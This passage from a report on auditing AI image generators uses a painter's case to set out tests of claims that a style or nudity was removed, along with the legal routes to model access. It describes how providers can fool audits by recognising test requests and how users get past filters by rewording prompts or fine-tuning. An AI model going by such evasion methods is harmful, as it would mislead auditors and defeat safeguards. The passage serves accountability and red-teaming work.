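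Tests for model substitution need only an API. For text services, *API-TAIL* (2026) detected a provider that swapped the model in 10% of replies, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. It calculates how probable each reply is under the claimed model, so the auditor must be able to run that model. *VerifyPrompt* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests image generators by finding a prompt that makes one generator draw something unexpected while others draw what the prompt describes, then sending that prompt to the suspect service. The test was right 92% of the time for DALL·E 3.

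That test needs a trusted API to the genuine generator. Its main experiments compare unrelated generators, such as DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, whereas Olvane's auditor has to distinguish two versions of one generator that may differ little except in how they draw her style. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also describes how dishonest providers can defeat such tests by recognising test requests and answering them with the right model, or by mixing outputs from two models.

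Even a perfect proof about the generator would not cover the filters. Song excludes external classifiers unless the developer commits to each one as a separate model. For a refusal claim, the filters matter more than the generator, and the developer changes them more often.

### Whether outside tests are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because requests alone can't rule out a failure. A developer who knows the test can also correct the outputs it covers without fixing the underlying flaw. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how to change an input to cause a failure instead of guessing, and can fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities.

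The tests on Stable Diffusion strongly support requiring access to the weights to verify removal claims. Erasure methods that gave similar results when testers asked for the erased concept by name gave very different results in tests that needed the weights. The case for this access is weaker for refusal claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it works with any design and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more. A removal claim clearly does, because it is about what the generator could do under conditions that the service doesn't allow.

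Developers object that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking a copy, and that other industries already manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. A developer could also let auditors write their tests on a mock model, then run them on the real one. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies try to recruit them. But Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to build a remote interface that is both flexible and secure, and that auditors may have weaker reasons than employees to obey the rules.

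Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to some requests than to others. Confidentiality agreements can protect a developer's methods, as they do in financial audits. They are less reassuring when the secret belongs to someone else, such as the people on a removal list or the owners of private training pictures. In those cases the developer should answer the auditor's question about Olvane without handing over the whole list or collection.

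Cost is the most practical objection. Training a second large generator without Olvane's paintings for comparison would cost far more than anyone is likely to spend on one painter. Supervised tests on the existing generator are much cheaper, though they take engineers' time and computing power. These objections justify limits on how an auditor works, but a black-box test still isn't evidence of removal. Developers still have strong reasons to offer as little access as they can, so an auditor's access may depend on who can compel developers to grant it.

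### An audit plan for Olvane's style

Suppose the developer claims to have edited its generator so that it retains no information about Olvane's style. The auditor could take the following steps, each requiring more from the developer than the one before.

1. Agree on the version, a panel of dealers and the level of resemblance that counts. The panel should first try to tell Olvane's paintings from her pupils'.
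2. Send requests that name her through the ordinary API. If the panel confirms an imitation, the edit has failed even at the simplest test, and the audit can stop.
3. Send 3,000 different requests that name her to the generator with the filters off. If none returns her style and the detector catches 80% of imitations, the rate for such requests is below 1 in 800, with 95% confidence.
4. Have the developer compare the weights from before and after the edit, and report how Olvane's name ranks among the agreed painters. If it doesn't stand out, ask what the edit was meant to do.
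5. On the developer's machines, search for a learned embedding of her style using ten of her paintings. Do the same for five painters whose work nobody has ever published.
6. Record the fingerprint of the weights, and have the developer state in writing that the public service uses them.

The fifth step replaces the expensive second generator. The generator can't have learned the unpublished painters' styles, so their results show how much of a style the search can supply by itself. If the panel recognised Olvane in 60 of 100 pictures and the other painters in about 20 of 100 each, the generator would probably have kept something of her style. If the figures were all about 20, the test would have found no sign of it. Some styles are easier to copy than others, so the five painters should have styles close to hers.

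### An audit plan for nudity

Whether the generator kept the concept or the tester supplied it matters less for nudity than for a style. To test a developer's claim that the generator can't produce nudity, the plan can therefore drop the unpublished painters and measure how much effort it takes to get a nude picture.

1. Define nudity by the body parts that are visible, restrict every request to invented adults, and agree on who may view and store the pictures.
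2. Send 500 explicit requests and 500 similar but permitted ones through the API with logs. Have people check the pictures that the output filter discarded. One confirmed nude there refutes the claim, even though no customer would have seen it.
3. If the filter discarded none, or the generator hardly ever ran, repeat the requests with the filters off.
4. If the pictures are still clean, try learned embeddings and then brief fine-tuning on licensed pictures of adults. Record how many pictures and training steps it takes before nudity appears, and repeat the test on the unedited version if the developer still has it.
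5. Search the training data only if the developer also claims to have excluded explicit images. Ask for the threshold of its filter, and have people check a random sample of the pictures it let through.

The second step could settle the matter within a day and requires no access to the weights. If the audit gets as far as fine-tuning, the auditor should report how much training it took to produce nudity instead of a pass or fail, because enough training could teach nudity to almost any generator that draws people. A result such as "nudity returned after training on 20 pictures" would show how little protection the edit would give if the weights leaked or customers could fine-tune the generator. If the developer then decides to rely on its filters, its commitment should cover the classifiers and their thresholds as well as the generator.

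## Getting that access through contracts, regulators and courts

Both audit plans soon require more access than an ordinary API account allows. Marit Olvane's auditor then needs either the developer's consent or help from someone who can compel the developer to cooperate. The routes differ in who can use them, what they give access to and whether they cover artists' styles.

| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Subject matter |
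|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or written permission | Anyone the developer accepts | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Styles, sexual content or both |
| Data request under the EU's Digital Services Act | Public-interest researchers who meet its conditions | Public data on very large platforms | Posts linked to a "systemic risk", such as sexual images of real people |
| EU evaluation of a general-purpose model | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model and its source code | The developer's duties under the AI Act, and systemic risks |
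| EU ban on certain sexual-image systems | Regulators | The sale and use of the system | Intimate images of real people; child abuse imagery |
| UK authorisation to test | People and organisations the government approves | Legal protection for the tester, but no access to the model | Child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | The other side's lawyers, and experts the court allows | Documents, training data, source code and stored pictures | Whatever the lawsuit is about |

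### Asking the developer

The simplest route is written permission. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, so an auditor should get its agreement before sending thousands of requests for forbidden pictures. The agreement should list the auditor's accounts so that OpenAI doesn't suspend them halfway through the test.

Olvane has little to offer OpenAI in return for such an agreement. A safe harbour would help people in her position by making outside tests of refusal claims less risky. It is a developer's standing promise not to suspend or sue testers who follow its rules, such as limiting their number of requests or reporting problems privately before publishing them. But a safe harbour for API users wouldn't give them access to the logs or the weights, so it would add little to the evidence on removal claims.

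A contracted red team, which a developer pays to attack its product, can get much more access, including to a version with the filters off. But the developer chooses the team and the questions, and may decide what to publish. Olvane's auditor would therefore want a contract that names her style as a subject of the test and lets the auditor publish a bad result.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators inside OpenAI could see far more of an image service than a customer can. However, both promises came out of a debate about how fast AI companies should develop their most capable models. Unless the terms mention image generation, an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities is unlikely to spend a week testing whether the service can imitate one painter's style.

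### Asking a platform for its data

Where people post generated images publicly, researchers can ask the platform for data instead of asking the developer for access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give data to public-interest researchers who meet several conditions. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes an attempt to use this rule by AlgorithmWatch, the watchdog organisation where he is head of tech research.

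AlgorithmWatch was building a system to find posts and apps that promote "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes. Apple and Google made data from their app stores fairly easy to get. Meta attached burdensome rules to its data, some of which made it harder to report the violations researchers found. X rejected a June 2025 request, writing that AlgorithmWatch had not shown a connection to the systemic risks covered by the law. X had sent the same text to many other applicants. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed X's staff, but got no answer.

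The request concerned posts promoting these tools, so the data wouldn't have shown what Grok could draw. But the same rule could support a study like the Center for Countering Digital Hate's, which sampled the pictures that Grok's account had published. Marsh's experience suggests a platform can hold up such a study for months. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for several breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

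### What the EU's ban requires

In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to its AI Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), they cover systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the two bans apply from 2 December 2026.

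Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban on intimate images. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent.

Most general image generators are not designed to undress people, so the important question is when the ban reaches a system with another purpose. The law's introductory paragraphs, called recitals, answer this in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A developer may not put such a system on the market if two conditions are both true:

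1. The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system.
2. The developer has no reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that outcome and correct misuse.

The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, checking prompts, filtering pictures and detecting abusive accounts. Under the recitals, the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the technical capability to make such images. A developer can therefore comply even if its generator can draw nudes well, provided that its filters work. The ban requires something close to a refusal claim, much of which a regulator could check through the public service.

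It is a demanding refusal claim, though, because the safeguards have to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden images, including when users try to get around them without significant technical modification. Rewording a refused request, as Virginia's investigators did with Grok, clearly requires no technical modification, while fine-tuning leaked weights probably does. The recitals don't settle what happens when the developer itself sells fine-tuning as a feature.

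The word "reproducible" also means that a single picture nobody can produce again may not be enough evidence under the ban. The recitals give no minimum success rate, so a tester should repeat each successful request and report how often it works.

Much of the material in this report falls outside the ban, including artists' styles and nude pictures of invented adults. The ban also excludes realistic pictures of real people if their intimate parts are covered and nobody is engaged in a sexual act. So the pictures of women in bikinis that X promised to stop in January would usually be lawful, but an app that made full nudes of the same women without their consent could break the ban.

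The ban also applies to some users. An organisation breaks it by using a system for the purpose of making intimate images of someone who hasn't consented, even if it does so to test the filters. The Reuters reporters avoided a similar problem by using photographs of themselves and one another. A European tester could do the same, but each person would have to consent explicitly to the kind of image the test might produce.

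### Powers over the model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a more direct power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either to check whether developers are meeting their duties or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* reports that the July amendments also revised the competence of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models, so anyone relying on this power should read the amended text.

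Olvane can't use this power herself. She would have to persuade the Commission that the image generator counts as a general-purpose model and that her complaint concerns one of the developer's duties. Those duties include having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content, which could help with a training-data claim, but they don't include keeping a promise about living artists' styles.

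### Government proceedings over Grok

Governments also used their existing powers to respond to Grok's images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the first responses in January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online platform regulator, opened an inquiry into whether X had broken existing laws, and French officials widened an earlier investigation of X to include deepfakes. India's technology ministry ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance, fix any shortcomings and report to the government.

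India's order came closest to an audit of the system, but the company would be auditing itself. The ministry would learn about the generator only if the report distinguished between what the model could produce and what the filters blocked.

According to the same article, some governments threatened to suspend X and Grok unless the company removed the ability to make such images. X responded only with its January paywall and limits on requests.

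The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November could reveal more about the generator, because a state that sues can ask the court for internal evidence, just as a private party can. Their claims concern sexual images and what the company told the public, so any evidence they obtain is unlikely to help a painter.

### Why some tests need the government's permission

Testing whether an image generator can produce child abuse imagery can itself be a crime. If the safeguard fails, the generator creates illegal material, and the tester may have committed an offence by causing this or by keeping the result, whatever the purpose of the test. Developers face this risk as much as outsiders do. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could make such images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if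 they tried. They couldn't find out when a safeguard had failed or check whether a repair had worked.

A developer in that position has to rely on indirect evidence, such as searches of the training data, when it promises that its generator can't produce this material. A safety report may list no failures in this category only because nobody was allowed to look for them.

In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to become "authorised testers" and examine models before release. The memorandum describes how the scheme should work:

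1. The Secretary of State writes regulations that create a defence to certain offences, and Parliament has to approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations to test, and can attach conditions.
3. An authorised tester who creates prohibited material during the test can use the defence.

The government can charge testers a fee and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. An earlier version of the bill covered only generators of child sexual abuse images. The November version also covered extreme pornography and intimate images shared or made without consent, so it applies to some sexual content involving adults, but not to artists' styles.

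The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but this did not immediately protect testers. Under the scheme in the memorandum, the defence depends on the regulations and on an individual authorisation. According to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide by the law firm DWF, the Act is not fully in force and parts of it await further regulations. A charity should therefore have its own authorisation before it sends any requests.

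Even then, the charity has only a defence against prosecution. The developer doesn't have to supply the model, switch off the filters or share its logs, so a charity with just an API account could still test only which requests the service refuses.

In the EU, a tester's legal protection depends on national law and may therefore differ between member states. The EU's new ban on systems that make child abuse imagery doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which excuses people who have a lawful reason for an act that would otherwise be a crime. The ban's recitals give red-teaming to check compliance as an example of such a reason.

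Neither would protect a tester in the United States from American law. An auditor there should leave this category out of the test unless a lawyer has confirmed that a specific exemption applies. For this reason, the audit plan for nudity uses only invented adults, and auditors shouldn't present its results as evidence about images of children.

### What artists obtained in court

Lawsuits provide the clearest examples of outsiders getting material that no API account offers. In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. Eight artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art website DeviantArt over the use of their work in training. One of them is Greg Rutkowski, whose name lost much of its effect in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

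The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed in January, lists what the developers of the generators had handed over by then.

| Developer | Documents | Training data | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 4,944 | Most of the relevant data, on hard drives and through Google's cloud service | Available for inspection |
| Runway | 22,984 | More than 60 terabytes from LAION-5B, an open image collection | Available for inspection |
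| Stability AI | 4,512 | About 100 terabytes, through Amazon's cloud service | Not mentioned |

The statement doesn't mention weights for any of the three. Source code contains the instructions for training and running a model but not the learned weights, so an expert with only the code couldn't run the recovery tests on these generators. The artists' main claim is that the companies copied their work during training, and they can support that with the training data.

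That data proved hard to use. Stability AI's 100 terabytes came as more than 260,000 files with no index. The average file is nearly 400 megabytes, so most files probably hold many pictures. The artists' lawyers wrote that Stability AI had refused to give them the guide it uses to navigate the files, or any record of which files belonged to which model. Stability AI replied that it had delivered the data the way it keeps it and that the artists hadn't asked for a guide.

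Without that record, Olvane's lawyer could find her paintings in the files and still be unable to show that a particular generator was trained on them.

The court also limited which data the artists could see. Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros required Midjourney to produce only the datasets that came from LAION. She considered the rest irrelevant to the artists' claims and disproportionate to the needs of the case. That limit may be reasonable for proving copying, since finding the paintings in one dataset is enough. But verifying a claim that Midjourney had never trained on an artist's work would require searching every dataset, including the ones it withheld.

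The artists and Midjourney also disputed how Midjourney chose pictures from the LAION collections. In a joint letter to the court, *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), the artists' lawyers quoted Midjourney as saying it had filtered the collections to prepare "a dataset of desirable images". They wanted the name, origin and purpose of each filter, the models each was used for, and the threshold for keeping or rejecting a picture. Midjourney answered that the artists had asked how it trains its models and hadn't mentioned filters, and that its documents already gave the filters' names and versions. It invited them to send a new question.

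The artists' last request matters because a filter's description is of little use without its threshold, as the two versions of Stable Diffusion 2 showed. An auditor checking a training-data claim should explicitly ask for each filter's threshold in the first request.

### Who may look at the evidence

Even after a court orders disclosure, the developer can object to the person who will examine the material. The artists chose Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who leads the project behind Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze alters digital artworks so that models can't accurately imitate the artist's style, and Nightshade alters pictures so that models trained on them give wrong results for certain prompts.

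In *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025), Judge Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Zhao from seeing the companies' source code and other highly confidential material. She accepted that he wouldn't misuse it intentionally. But his tools make image generators less reliable, which in her view put him "in functional competition" with the developers, and he hadn't agreed to stop working on such tools during the case. She also found that the artists could hire another expert, though she acknowledged that few were qualified. The district judge upheld her decision in August 2025.

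Six months after her order, the artists' lawyers asked for more time, partly because they had trouble finding a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. Olvane could face the same problem. The researchers who know most about protecting a style from generators, or recovering one after erasure, have often published work that a developer could call hostile. An audit contract should name the expert before any dispute over access begins.

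Confidentiality also limits what the artist learns. In the January statement, both sides were waiting for the court to approve a category of evidence that only outside lawyers could see. If Olvane sued and her lawyers found her paintings in evidence of that kind, they might not be allowed to tell her. In the public copy of the letter about Midjourney's filters, the passages on what its watermark filter did are blacked out.

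### A checkable sample of Midjourney's pictures

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over pictures of their characters. The most useful evidence in the case is the output Midjourney generated for its customers. Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) describes two court orders that set out how the company must hand over a sample of that output.

Midjourney stores each request with its results as a "job". The orders group jobs by character, using lists of keywords. For each group, Midjourney runs every job's identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. It then sorts the numbers and hands over the 385 jobs with the lowest numbers. It must also give the studios every matching identifier and its number, so they can repeat the sorting, confirm that Midjourney didn't pick favourable jobs, and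 see how many jobs matched.

A sample of 385 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence, which is fine for a common result but too wide for a rare one. If 8 of the 385 jobs showed the character, the true share could be between about 0.9% and 4%, or roughly 9,000 to 40,000 jobs in a million. If none did, the true share could still be as high as 0.8%.

This design fixes two weaknesses of the studies that sampled Grok's public posts. It includes jobs that customers made in private, and Midjourney has to supply pictures from its own systems, including any that are no longer online. Each job also comes with more than twenty other pieces of information, including the results from Midjourney's moderation systems, so the studios can see whether a filter recognised a picture and whether the customer received it.

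For Olvane, a similar order could use her name as the keyword. If fewer than 385 customers had ever typed it, Midjourney could hand over every job that included it. The sample would show how often requests naming her had produced her style. That is better evidence about a claim that the generator refuses such requests than any test she could afford. It would miss customers who described her pictures without naming her.

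In June 2026 another magistrate judge ruled that the studios didn't have to disclose prompts that they had tried while preparing the lawsuit but hadn't used in it (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). It is unclear how many prompts the studios needed for each published example, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026). The pictures in the complaint can therefore show that Midjourney produced the characters, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Midjourney challenged the limits on disclosure, and the Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge had questioned them.

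Courts have gone further with text models. Minerva26 reports that OpenAI had to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, after a judge rejected its proposal to hand over only those matching certain search terms. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order for a complete training dataset, and another that let The New York Times' side examine ChatGPT's source code under secure conditions. These orders make it harder for an image developer to argue that such access is impossible. But a court grants access only to people whose legal claims the evidence would help decide. Since copying a style may not be unlawful in itself, Olvane would probably have to sue over something else, such as the copying of her paintings for training. The evidence she received would then be about that claim.
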